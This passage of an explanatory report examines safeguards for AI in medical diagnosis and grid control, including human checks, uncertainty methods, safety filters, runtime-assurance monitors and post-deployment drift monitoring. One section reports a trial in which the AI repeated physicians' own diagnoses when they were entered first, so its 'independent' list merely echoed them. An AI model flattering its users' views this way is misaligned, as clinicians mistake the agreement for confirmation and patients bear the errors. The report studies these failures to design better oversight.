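These models are old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But Bean and colleagues also found that neither exam scores nor simulated patients predicted how well real people would do, so a newer model's exam score is no evidence that the gap has closed. Testing with real users is the only direct way to find out. In the meantime, a chatbot for patients shouldn't depend on the patient to notice its mistakes.

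### Ways to strengthen the check

RSNA, the radiologists' society, reports that Dratsch has suggested showing users how probable each output is, teaching them how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a version of the first idea. In it, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic light that combined the ratings of three models from other families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

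The benefit may be smaller for errors that a model makes on its own. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the other three models were not especially likely to share them. When a question is hard for all language models, all four may get it wrong, and the light could still be green. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, models from different companies often failed on the same question. A hospital should therefore test such a signal on errors its own system has made.

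Having the doctor decide before seeing the AI's answer preserves an independent opinion, but it doesn't fully protect against the AI's errors. CORA's users all answered first, and they still gave up 17 of 48 right answers when CORA was wrong. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who answered first scored 8.9 points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw the AI first. That comparison is a poor test of protection against errors, because following the AI usually helps when the AI is better than the physician. When the physicians who answered first then saw the AI's analysis, their scores on these decisions rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

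In the trial, the AI also tended to repeat physicians' diagnoses when they entered them first. In a sample of 58 cases, its supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, and 3% of the time when the AI did. A doctor could easily mistake that agreement for confirmation. The doctor and the AI should therefore each finish their analysis before receiving the other's.

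Regular practice without AI is the obvious answer to skill loss, and experts called for it after the colonoscopy study, according to The Decoder. Nobody has yet shown how much practice is enough. In medicine, practice also leaves some patients without the AI's help, while grid operators can practice in a simulator, where a mistake harms no one.

Planted test cases measure how well a human check works, though they don't improve it by themselves. Airport security software already inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to see whether screeners notice. A hospital could likewise add old scans with known cancers, deliberately mislabeled as normal, to a radiologist's worklist. If the radiologist caught 50 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate would be between about 40% and 60%, which is precise enough to distinguish a useful check from one that exists in name only. The hospital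 would have to keep these cases out of real patients' records. For power grid operators, planted errors belong in a simulator, because false data in a live control room could cause an accident.

### When a human override makes things worse

If measurements show that experts catch too few of the machine's mistakes, and nobody can raise that rate, the logical conclusion is to remove their override. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel and colleagues (2026) make this case for much of medicine. They argue that AI alone is likely to become better than physicians, whether or not the physicians use AI, at taking histories, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing by the guidelines and managing chronic disease. Keeping a human in the loop to correct errors would then, they write, be "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance."

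Emanuel and colleagues' general evidence is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, summarized in Epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). Adding a person improved results when people were better than the AI at the task and worsened them when the AI was better. The checker's arithmetic predicts this pattern. Emanuel and colleagues make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians.

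Epocrates notes that almost all the medical evidence comes from written cases and simulations, and that two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* (2026), Ranji objects that better performance on separate tasks doesn't necessarily mean better care, and cites the Kenyan trial of AI Consult as an example. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. Many people wouldn't, but his question is more about what patients want than about accuracy.

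A more serious problem is that a written case already includes a clinician's work, such as questioning the patient. Removing the doctor removes that work as well as the doctor's ability to override the AI, and Bean and colleagues' results show how much information can be lost when patients supply it themselves. The argument for using AI alone is therefore strongest where the input is standardized and needs little human judgment, such as a retinal photograph.

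Hospitals could also let doctors overrule the AI only for a stated reason, such as a fact it didn't have or an error of a kind that people reliably recognize. Doctors would then overturn fewer correct outputs but still catch the large tumor reported as normal. A grid company could apply the same rule to recommendations for changing plants' output. An operator who knows that a crew is working in a substation should be able to refuse a switching plan there at once. An operator who merely finds a plan odd could first run it through the conventional program, if there is time.

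## How can a wrong output be kept from causing serious harm?

An operator who has time can check an odd-looking plan with a conventional program. But there may not be time, or a wrong plan may not look odd, so engineers also build safeguards that don't depend on anyone noticing a mistake. These can reject an input, withhold or change an output, or limit the damage after a wrong output takes effect.

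### Keeping unfamiliar cases out

An operating envelope protects people only if something enforces it. The National Academies committee describes racing drones, trained by reinforcement learning, that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions easily beat the drones. A hospital or grid company would want to know that its system had left familiar conditions before the system acted.

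Simple rules can do much to keep a system within the conditions it was tested in. An image file usually records which machine took it, so mammogram software can reject files from untested machines. A grid controller can be programmed not to act when demand is outside the tested range, or when a line that was working in every test is out of service.

Rules catch only the problems that someone anticipated. In eye screening, chest X-rays or photographs of the outside of the eye can end up among the retinal images, according to *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). Software without an input check would grade those too. A valid retinal photograph showing a disease missing from the training data is harder to catch. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to catch both kinds of input by measuring how far each one is from the training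 data.

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 methods for detecting unfamiliar images on tissue slides, surgical videos and brain scans. With each method set to accept 95% of familiar images, relying on the model's own confidence also let through 92% of unfamiliar but similar ones, such as slides of a different cancer. The second-best method let through 49%.

The best method let through only 12%, but Gutbrod and colleagues warn that this figure may be misleading. The method detected changes of scanner or staining well, but did much worse when the slides came from the same scanner and only the cell type differed. The researchers also tuned the methods on other unfamiliar images from the same collections, which a clinic facing something new couldn't do.

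Confidence is a poor guide because a model can be more confident about images it wasn't built for. One model in the study identified surgical instruments. Its average confidence when it labeled something a grasper was 79% in familiar videos and 94% in videos of a different operation, performed by a robot on pigs.

Suppose a clinic uses a check as good as the second-best method on 1,000 images, 10 of which are unfamiliar. The check would reject about 50 familiar images and 5 unfamiliar ones, and the other 5 unfamiliar images would reach the software. The check is worth having if a rejected image takes a technician only a few minutes to handle, but the clinic can't assume that every accepted image is familiar.

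### Passing doubtful cases to a person

Selective prediction tests the output in a similar way. The software answers only when its confidence is above a chosen threshold, and a person handles the remaining cases. The table gives invented results for 1,000 patients.

| Lowest confidence accepted | Cases the software handles | Errors among them | Cases passed to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 1,000 | 60 | 0 |
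| 80% | 800 | 20 | 200 |
| 95% | 500 | 5 | 500 |

Moving to the 80% threshold prevents up to 40 errors with 200 human readings, or one error per 5 readings. Raising it to 95% prevents at most 15 more with another 300 readings, or one per 20. These figures assume the person gets every case right, which is optimistic because the cases passed on are the difficult ones.

A system that passes some cases on to avoid errors can perform worse at a new site. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* describes a system that handled 32% of cases from its original source itself and got 98% of them right. On images from a different collection, it handled only 11.5% and got 93% right. Per 1,000 patients, that is about 7 errors among 324 cases from the original source and 8 among 115 from the new one, so the system passed on far more cases without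 making fewer errors.

Developers can choose the threshold so that accuracy on the accepted cases is very likely to exceed a stated level. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tried such a method on skin and tissue images. Rejecting more cases raised the accuracy they could guarantee, until too few accepted cases remained to estimate accuracy precisely. With 10,000 test images instead of 1,000, they could guarantee higher accuracy on the tissue images.

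A grid controller can also pass doubtful situations to an operator, but these will tend to come during storms and outages, when the operator is busiest.

### Listing every plausible answer

Conformal prediction lets software give more than one answer when it is unsure. It works with any trained model that assigns probabilities. For example, software that grades diabetic eye disease as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative (the most advanced stage) could return two grades instead of one.

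1. Collect *n* patients whose true grade is known and whose images played no part in training.
2. Give each patient the score *s* = 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to that patient's true grade. A high score means the model thought the truth unlikely.
3. Choose a tolerable error rate α (alpha). Sort the scores from lowest to highest and let *q* be the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
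4. For a new patient, list every grade for which 1 − *p* ≤ *q*.

With 19 patients and an error rate of 10%, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th score is 0.70, the software lists every grade with a probability of at least 30%.

| New patient | None | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Proliferative | Grades listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 6% | 85% | 5% | 2% | Moderate |
| B | 1% | 9% | 48% | 36% | 6% | Moderate, severe |
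| C | 24% | 26% | 22% | 18% | 10% | None of the five |

Patient B needs a specialist to decide between two grades, and patient C needs one because no grade was likely enough. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* proposes the same rule for blood cells, with a pathologist reviewing any list that is empty or has more than one type.

The list contains the true grade at least 90% of the time if the new patient comes from the same population as the other 19. The new patient's score is then equally likely to fall in any of the 20 positions when all 20 scores are sorted. In 18 of those positions, it is no higher than *q*, so the true grade is on the list. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the general proof, which holds even for a poor model, although a poor model produces longer lists.

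### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over all patients. Mehrtens and colleagues give the example of a clinic where 95% of patients are white and 5% are Black. The lists could contain the right answer for 92% of the white patients but only 62% of the Black patients and still average above 90%. In their tests on skin images, the lists met the overall target but included melanoma, a dangerous cancer, less often than promised, and ordinary moles more often. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can guarantee the promised rate for each kind of case without further assumptions about the data.

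Grid forecasts have the same weakness. A forecast that gives a range for each day's peak demand could be wrong on the five hottest days of every year and still be right on 98.6% of days.

The 90% guarantee is also an average over all the groups of patients that could have been used to set the threshold, so the rate for any one group may be higher or lower. With only 19 patients, there is about a 1 in 12 chance that the lists will contain the correct answer less than 80% of the time. With 1,000, the rate would almost always be within 3 percentage points of 90%.

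When there are only two possible answers, such as sick and healthy, the guarantee can be nearly worthless. Mehrtens and colleagues note that software could meet a 90% target by answering "sick or healthy" for 90% of patients and giving a single wrong answer for the other 10%, so that every definite answer was wrong. They therefore advise against treating a list of one as a reliable diagnosis, as some researchers have done, and recommend selective prediction instead.

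Distribution shift removes the guarantee, because the new patient no longer comes from the same population. In *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026) set thresholds on one collection of retinal photographs and tested them on others. In one outside collection, lists that should have contained the true grade 95% of the time did so 71% to 74% of the time, depending on the method. In another, one model using a standard method produced lists that included the true grade for only 75% of patients with severe disease. A method that limited each list to neighboring grades raised this to 94.5%, but its lists contained three of the five grades on average, which leaves much of the diagnosis to the doctor.

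*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) reports a more extreme result from a small stress test of five kidney disease models on 97 patients from another hospital, with 7 of the 24 inputs missing. Each model's list of possible answers was meant to include the correct one for 90% of patients, but did so for only 21% to 25%. One model gave every patient a single definite answer and was right for 23 of the 97. Calling everyone sick would have scored the same, since 23 patients had the disease. Few hospitals would use a model with so many inputs missing, but a doctor who saw only its output would have had no sign that it was unreliable.

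Detecting a shift isn't enough to determine whether the lists still work. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), coverage (how often the list contains the right answer) after a shift ranged from 12% to 100% across prediction tasks, while standard detectors flagged a shift in all of them. The reliable remedy is to reset the threshold using data from local patients. When the blood cell researchers did this with 1,000 images from the new source, the lists contained the right type 90.2% of the time. This requires an expert to label 1,000 images at every site, and again after every important change.

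### Correcting a controller's actions

For a grid controller, engineers can do more than express doubt. A safety filter takes the AI's proposed action and, if it would break a limit, replaces it with the closest action that breaks none. If the AI proposes outputs *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on for the power plants, the filter chooses outputs *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on that

minimize (*a*₁ − *p*₁)² + (*a*₂ − *p*₂)² + …

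while satisfying every limit. If the proposal is already safe, the filter leaves it alone.

Suppose two plants send power to a city partly over a line rated at 100 MW. The line carries 0.6 MW of each megawatt from plant A and 0.2 MW of each megawatt from plant B. The AI proposes 150 MW from A and 100 MW from B. The line would then carry 0.6 × 150 + 0.2 × 100 = 110 MW, which is 10 MW over its rating.

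The filter could cut A alone by 16.7 MW or B alone by 50 MW. The closest safe plan instead cuts both in proportion to their effect on the line, A by 15 MW and B by 5 MW. The line then carries 0.6 × 135 + 0.2 × 95 = 100 MW, and a plant inside the city supplies the missing 20 MW.

Now suppose another line has gone out of service and the filter's grid model doesn't include the change. Each megawatt from A now puts 0.7 MW on the line instead of 0.6. The filter makes the same correction and calculates 100 MW, but the line actually carries 0.7 × 135 + 0.2 × 95 = 113.5 MW, so the filter has allowed an overload. Setting the filter's limit to 88 MW instead of 100 would have kept the true flow just below the rating, but it would also have left 12 MW of the line's capacity unused whenever the model was right. The filter's protection therefore depends on the accuracy of its grid model, and someone has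 to decide how much capacity to give up in case the model is wrong.

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) tested a simple filter in Grid2Op, the simulator used in the grid competitions. The filter simulated each proposed action one step ahead and blocked any that would load a line above 98% of its limit. Each run lasted up to 200 steps and included the loss of a line.

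| Controller | Average steps before failure (maximum 200) | Average peak line loading | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| The same with a filter | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-layer controller with a filter | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The filter helped a great deal, but lines still reached 114% of their limit, probably because it replaced each blocked action with doing nothing, which can also cause an overload after a line is lost. According to the paper's appendix, the controllers could only disconnect a line or leave the grid alone, so no filter could have reduced a power plant's output. The two-layer controller chose from a preset list of safe switching options, and that list may have contributed as much to its success as the filter did.

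Malik's results are preliminary. They come from 20 runs per controller, and the paper's figures are still placeholders. On a larger grid, reinforcement learning without the filter also lasted all 200 steps. Most importantly, the filter used the simulator's own grid model, so the test couldn't show what happens when that model is wrong. Malik names this as a limitation.

A filter that checks only one step ahead can also approve a series of safe actions that leads to a situation with no safe action left. Engineers can make it check further ahead, but each extra step takes more computing time and lets any error in the model build up in its predictions.

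### Handing over before a limit is crossed

Runtime assurance uses a simple monitor to track the grid. If the grid nears a limit, the monitor switches control from the AI to a backup controller simple enough for engineers to verify completely. It doesn't correct the AI's individual actions.

The handover has to happen early enough for the backup to work. Suppose the flow on the 100 MW line can rise by 2 MW a minute, the backup needs 4 minutes to stop the rise, and the meter may read 2 MW too low. The monitor then has to act when the meter reads 100 − (4 × 2) − 2 = 90 MW. This margin protects against a gradual rise, but no handover is quick enough if a parallel line fails and its 60 MW shifts over at once. The monitor must therefore also check in advance that the grid can survive the loss of any single component, which is known as the N-1 rule.

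This arrangement makes testing easier. Suppose the AI does something dangerous once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup fail once in every 10,000 times they are needed. If those failures are independent, a dangerous action takes effect once in 10 million hours. Testing a controller for that rate directly would take 30 million hours without a failure. Testing the parts separately is practical, requiring about 3,000 hours for the AI and 30,000 simulated emergencies for the monitor and backup. However, the combined failure rate is still ten times higher than the strictest target for controllers allows, and independence is easy to lose. If the AI, the monitor and the backup all use the same state estimator, one wrong estimate can make all three fail.

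David Dalrymple, who leads the Safeguarded AI program at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, wants to go further. In *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025), he proposes writing limits such as a minimum voltage as equations and requiring the AI to supply a mathematical proof that its actions will respect them. A separate program would check the proof before anyone used the system. The proof applies only while the real grid matches the equations. In the example of the missing line, the line would still overload even though the proof was correct. Dalrymple also wants continuous monitoring of whether the grid matches the equations.

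### Protection that doesn't depend on the AI

Grids already have automatic layers that would keep working if a controller, its filter and its backup all failed. Protective relays and automatic load shedding need neither a forecast nor a state estimate. Grid operators combine these layers in a defense plan. Great Britain's plan, published by its system operator NESO, includes automatic schemes for low frequency, high frequency and voltage collapse.

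These layers act late and bluntly. A relay protects a line by disconnecting it, which shifts its power onto other lines, and load shedding protects the grid by blacking out part of it. These layers also work only against the kinds of failures their designers expected.

The blackout of April 28, 2025, in Spain and Portugal shows how much harm a grid failure can cause when it isn't contained. More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The expert panel that investigated the blackout for ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, did not list AI among the causes. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) calls it the first blackout of its kind because the problem was excessively high voltage.

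Operators control voltage largely through reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage nearby. In the half hour before the blackout, operators calmed two episodes of unstable swings in the grid by cutting exports and reconnecting lines. Those steps also left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage.

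| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, cutting off 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, a further 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

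Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss raised the voltage further and caused more plants to disconnect. The protection devices, each meant to protect its own plant's equipment, together disconnected more than 2,500 MW in about 78 seconds. Some acted at a lower voltage than the rules allowed, or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

Carbon Brief reports that the frequency, normally 50 hertz in Europe, then fell to 48 and automatic load shedding began. The load-shedding plan worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. Its designers had prepared mainly for a shortage of power, and disconnecting customers does not lower the voltage and may even raise it, because the lines then carry less power. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, also concluded that the defense systems could not isolate an incident of this kind.

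Other defenses had too little margin or too little time. Spain allowed the voltage on its main lines to reach 435 kilovolts, but some plants were required to stay connected only up to that level. Operators had to switch shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, by hand. About 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. In the panel's simulations, more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Heavier spinning machinery, which slows changes in frequency, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of the European grid.

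The panel recommended automatic control of the reactors, wider margins, and defense plans that respond to fast voltage changes. None of these measures requires AI, but designers of safety filters face the same problem as the designers of the defense plan, because both kinds of safeguard respond only to the conditions they were designed to detect. Malik's filter checks how heavily lines are loaded. The trouble in Spain began with lines that were loaded too lightly, so that check would not have triggered a veto.

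### What medicine has instead

A safety filter needs limits that can be expressed mathematically, such as "no line may carry more than 100 MW." Such limits can rule out few diagnostic errors, so medicine relies more on further evidence and on having time to collect it.

A confirmatory test is the most effective protection against false alarms. In the earlier example of 100,000 people, the software flagged 450 sick people and 4,975 healthy ones. Suppose everyone flagged has a second test that finds 95% of the sick and clears 99% of the healthy, with errors unrelated to the software's. False alarms would then fall from 4,975 to about 50. But the second test would also miss about 22 of the 450 sick people, raising the total missed to about 72, including the 50 whom the software cleared and who were therefore never sent for a second test.

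A second reading of every image can catch those misses, but it brings back much of the work the software was meant to save. Requiring a second reading only where a miss is most likely, such as for women with dense breasts or a family history of cancer, would add less work. Symptoms should also take priority over a clear result, so a woman who finds a lump needs an examination even if software cleared her mammogram last month.

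Some medical limits, mostly on treatment, can be written as equations. An ordering system can block a prescription for more than 4 grams of acetaminophen a day, a common maximum for adults, whether a doctor or a language model drafted it. It can also restrict software to ordering from a short list of low-risk tests. Such limits prevent some of the worst results of a wrong diagnosis. But they can't block a normal dose of the wrong drug, and a dose that is safe for most adults may harm someone with liver disease unless the rule accounts for it.

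The last resort is to switch the software off. This is usually safer in a clinic than in a control room, because the patient still gets ordinary care, though later. A grid needs controlling every second, so its controller has to stay on until something else takes over.

Returning to manual work also requires enough staff. Suppose a screening program handles 1,000 mammograms a week. Without AI, two radiologists read each one, for a total of 2,000 readings. With AI, the program needs only 1,100 readings a week, and it has kept enough radiologists to do 1,200. If the software is unavailable for two weeks, they can do 2,400 readings, enough to finish 1,200 of the 2,000 exams. Once the software is back, the other 800 exams require about 880 readings. The radiologists can do 100 extra readings a week, so clearing the backlog takes nearly nine weeks. Such a delay may be acceptable in screening,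 but a hospital that uses AI to find strokes would need a plan for the first hour, such as having radiologists read all emergency head scans in order of arrival.

On the grid, manual fallback can be too slow. The operators had the shunt reactors and knew how to use them, but the cascade took less time than switching them by hand. Where a failure can spread that fast, the fallback has to be automatic too.

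### One model at many sites

Most of these safeguards protect one site at a time. They offer less protection when many sites use the same model, because the same input can cause the same failure at all of them at once.

Suppose software controls 1,000 batteries of 5 MW each, and each battery is wrongly disconnected 1% of the time. If the batteries fail independently, about 10 are off at any moment, for a loss of 50 MW, and there are hardly ever more than 25 off at once. If they all run the same model and respond to the same change in frequency, they may all disconnect together 1% of the time. The average loss is still 50 MW, but each failure now removes 5,000 MW at once, about twice what Spain lost in the 78 seconds before its grid collapsed. Tests of any single battery would give the same result in both cases.

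Rooftop solar panels in Spain behaved somewhat like this, without any AI. Many had protection that disconnected them when the voltage rose too high. Data from two solar inverter manufacturers showed panels disconnecting as the voltage on the main grid rose. Each system was tiny, and grid operators could not see or control most of them, but together the disconnections added to the imbalance.

The N-1 rule doesn't cover this, because it considers the loss of one component at a time. Grid operators could extend it by treating all the equipment that runs the same model as a single component. They would then have to keep enough reserve to survive its loss, or limit how much equipment may depend on one model. In the battery example, a limit of 1,000 MW per model would require at least five models. These might still share training data or a faulty sensor, so operators would need to test whether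 they fail together.

Shared failures occur in medicine too. Hundreds of hospitals used Epic's first sepsis model, which relied on a flawed definition of sepsis. A second AI reader from the same company, or one trained on the same images, would add little protection. Similarly, a hospital that sends its difficult cases to a larger center gains less if that center uses the same software.

Hospitals can limit the harm from a faulty update by installing it in stages. If a company sends an update to 5 of 100 clinics first, a serious fault initially reaches only 5% of patients, and those 5 clinics can return to the old version. This works only if someone notices the fault before the other 95 clinics install the update. A program that rejects every image would be obvious within an hour, but the earlier example's fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85% would be harder to notice because it would add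 only 7 or 8 misses a year across the 5 clinics.

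## How are failures noticed once a system is in use?

A model can get worse without a software update, because the patients, the machines or the grid around it change. Unlike an update, these changes may go unnoticed, so hospitals and grid companies have to keep checking a system for as long as they use it. Most of these checks produce results much sooner on a grid than in a clinic.

### Why a model that passed its tests gets worse

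| What changes | In diagnosis | On the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A hospital replaces its scanners or begins to serve older patients | New solar farms and data centers alter the daily pattern of supply and demand |
| Outcomes | A new treatment makes a once-dangerous set of symptoms less dangerous | Cheap night rates lead people to charge cars at night, so the same weather no longer means the same demand |
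| Use | Staff run a tool for adults on children's scans | Operators use a planning forecast for decisions in real time |

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses "covariate shift" for a change in the inputs alone and "concept drift" for a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome.

A system's inputs can change suddenly. In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), Britain's Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast screening site that installed a routine upgrade to its mammography system. The AI's recall rate tripled, and it flagged nearly half of all exams. The upgrade had altered the contrast and processing of the images, though the AI itself had not changed. A new threshold for the upgraded system brought the rate back to normal while keeping sensitivity high.

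The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm to predict which patients will die or enter a hospital within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied it to the records of more than 5 million veterans a year and looked at the 10% with the highest scores. The share of these patients who died or entered a hospital fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores, which meant about 18,000 more false alarms.

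However, the algorithm had become only slightly worse at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones. Among all veterans, the share who died or entered a hospital fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. That drop alone would have lowered the 18.3% to about 15%, even if sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same. Only about a third of the decline came between the 2019 and 2020 scores, which Kolla and colleagues compared to isolate the effect of the early pandemic. Nineteen inputs also shifted, including the number of office visits, but retraining the algorithm without the inputs most likely to be responsible didn't reduce the decline. A team that noticed only the extra false alarms could have mistaken their cause and spent months on the wrong repair.

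The Royal College uses a hypothetical case to show how a change in use can cause harm. A hospital's triage tool moves abnormal head scans to the top of the radiologist's list, but its makers designed it only for adults. A radiographer scans a child and notices bleeding in the brain but assumes the tool will flag it, and the child waits several hours. Tests of the tool's accuracy on adults would not reveal this problem.

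### Counting missed cancers

Suppose a screening program sees 1,000 women a week and 0.5% of them, or five, have cancer. If the software's sensitivity drops from 90% to 80%, it will miss one cancer a week instead of one every two weeks, which adds 26 missed cancers a year. If each missed cancer is found a year later, the program's records will look normal for the first year after the drop.

Even then, the extra misses are hard to distinguish from bad luck. The program used to miss an average of two cancers every four weeks and now misses an average of four. But at the old rate, about one four-week period in seven would still have four or more misses by chance.

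A cumulative-sum chart deals with this by adding up small excesses over time. Let *x*ₜ be the number of misses in period *t*, and choose a reference value *k* between the normal rate and the rate that would cause concern. The running total is

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*),

starting from zero, and the alarm sounds when it reaches a chosen level *h*. With *k* = 3, suppose the numbers of misses in five successive periods are 2, 5, 4, 1 and 6. The running total is then 0, 2, 3, 1 and 4. If *h* is 4, the alarm sounds in the fifth period.

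The choice of *h* trades speed against false alarms. The table gives averages for this program, assuming that misses occur at random.

| Alarm level *h* | Time between false alarms when sensitivity is still 90% | Time to an alarm once the extra misses begin to surface |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 months | 10 weeks |
| 4 | 6.5 years | 17 weeks |
| 6 | 32 years | 25 weeks |

At a level of 4, the alarm sounds about 69 weeks after sensitivity falls, including the year before the first extra miss surfaces. By then, the software has wrongly cleared about 35 more women than it would have at its old sensitivity. Lowering the level to 2 would sound the alarm seven weeks sooner and avoid three or four missed cancers, but it would also cause an unnecessary investigation every 15 months. Many programs would accept that, though neither setting shortens the initial one-year delay.

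Simulations of clinical risk models for 16 diseases show the same trade-off. In *KAISEN* (2026), raising the alarm threshold from 4 to 8 standard deviations cut false alarms from 59 to 11 across 48 runs. But the charts then detected 38 of the 48 artificial shifts instead of 41, and the average delay for detected shifts rose from 1.5 to 2.9 monitoring periods.

Gomon and Nelissen (2022) warn in *CGR-CUSUM* that a wrong reference value can cause both false alarms and long delays in detection. They developed a more general chart for outcomes that take time to appear and tried it on a Dutch register of joint replacements.

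### Signals that arrive sooner

Radiologists would find very few of the software's misses by rereading exams it had cleared. Even at a sensitivity of 80%, rereading a random tenth of the cleared exams would uncover at most one missed cancer every ten weeks. Hospitals therefore also track things they can measure right away. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests tracking the share of exams flagged, how long results take, and how often the AI and the radiologist disagree. For example, if disagreement about collapsed lungs rose from 3% to 8% over two audits, a department could review those cases and watch new ones more closely until it found the cause.

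These signals reveal some failures much better than others. With a specificity of 95%, the software in the screening program flags about 54 women a week. If a scanner upgrade triples this number, the change is obvious within a day or two. But if sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, the software flags only one woman fewer every two weeks. That drop can't be seen in the flag rate, because chance alone moves the weekly number up or down by about seven.

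A fixed set of old cases is a better test for a faulty update. If a clinic runs every new version on the same 500 known cancers, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% lowers the number found from 450 to about 400, and staff see the drop the same day. This test can't detect a change in scanners or patients, because the images predate it. Staff can look for those changes by comparing new inputs with past ones. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of such methods, describes researchers who applied a cumulative-sum chart to a measure of shift in the recordings from two COVID-19 audio collections. A shift in inputs is only a reason to investigate, because accuracy may not have changed.

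Tools built on language models need the fixed test most, because a hospital may not know when the model changes. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) notes that such tools may send queries to models that change often and are not themselves medical devices. A hospital also has to submit each test question several times to distinguish the effects of an update from ordinary variation in the model's answers.

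### When a useful prediction looks wrong

Outcomes can mislead even once they are known, because doctors act on the AI's output. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) examine software that predicts which patients will soon return to the hospital. Suppose it flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would return without extra care. Doctors arrange early follow-up appointments for all 100, which keep 10 of the 30 out of the hospital. The records then show that only 20% of the flagged patients returned, although the software was right about 30%, and this gap grows as the appointments prevent more returns.

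One remedy is to decide at random which patients get a follow-up appointment and judge the software separately in each group. This gives the cleanest evidence, but some high-risk patients go without an appointment that might help them. The alternative is to adjust ordinary records for the doctors' choices, which works only if the records contain the reasons for those choices.

Diagnosis has a related problem, because a screening result affects who gets a definitive test. Doctors perform biopsies on women whom the software flags, but rarely on those it clears. A screening program that counted only cancers confirmed soon after screening would find almost no missed cancers, however many there were.

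### What adverse-event reports and recalls reveal

When nobody at a hospital is measuring accuracy, regulators depend on people to report individual failures. Babic and colleagues found 943 reports to the FDA between 2010 and 2023 about 823 AI devices. Of those reports, 594 were about two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor. About 91% of the reports described malfunctions. Only two described deaths, and neither indicated that the device was to blame.

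None of the reports gave the location of the event, 32% had no date, and 73% didn't indicate whether a health professional had made the report. There is also no count of how often each device was used, so nobody can calculate a failure rate. A product may have many reports only because its maker is conscientious about filing them. A platform for monitoring patients' heartbeats had only two reports, but both concerned emergency alerts that never reached the intended staff.

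An analysis of 266 reports on devices that use machine learning found that 16% of the reports described actual harm and 4% described near misses (cited in Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026, *From model failure to system harm*).

More seriously, people report only what they recognize as an error. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. The device is badly wrong, but no single result proves it, since a patient with an 80% chance may well be healthy. Similarly, a doctor whose patient had sepsis but got no alert from Epic's first model had no reason to report a malfunction. Researchers discovered how much the model missed only by comparing its scores with the outcomes of thousands of hospital stays. Doctors may also ignore a tool they find useless without reporting it.

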